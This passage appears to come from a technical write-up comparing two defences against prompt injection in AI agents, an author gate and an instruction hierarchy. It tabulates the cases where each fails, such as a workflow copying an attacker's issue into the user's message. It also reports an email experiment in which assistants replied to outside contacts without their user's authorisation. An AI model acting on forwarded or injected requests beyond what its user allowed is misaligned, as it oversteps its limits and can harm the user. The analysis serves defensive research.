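An author gate fails when its labels are wrong or when text reaches the model by a route it doesn't cover. A hierarchy fails when the model misjudges a text it has read. Several of these failures are separate, so one defence can make up for the other:

| Situation | Author gate at m = 2 | Instruction hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Cy posts a persuasive false story | Withholds it | Depends on the model's judgement |
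| A software fault gives Cy's issue level 2 | Admits it | The model may still disregard it |
| Ana refers to Ben's fix | Withholds the fix, so the agent may misunderstand her | The model can read the fix |
| A workflow copies Cy's issue into the user's message | Fails if it checks only tool results | Gives Cy's words the user's rank |

In the last case both defences can fail for the same reason, because the workflow has lost track of who wrote the text.

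Both methods can also fail when a trusted person passes on a request that goes too far. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague forwards a message from an outside contact and makes two requests. The assistant may carry out one, such as updating a tracker, but its user has not authorised the other, a reply to the outside contact. An author gate would not prevent the reply, because it would admit the colleague's email with both requests. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outside contact in 65 per cent of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

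For a team that uses both defences, the chance that an attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(gate admits the text) × P(model follows it, once admitted)

If a gate let through one attack in 20 and the model followed one in 100, the overall success rate would probably be higher than the one in 2,000 you get by multiplying the two rates. A model's usual failure rate comes from tests on all kinds of attack, but the attacks that pass a gate tend to come from a trusted account or sit inside a trusted person's message. The email experiment suggests that models are much easier to fool with words that seem to come from someone they should obey.
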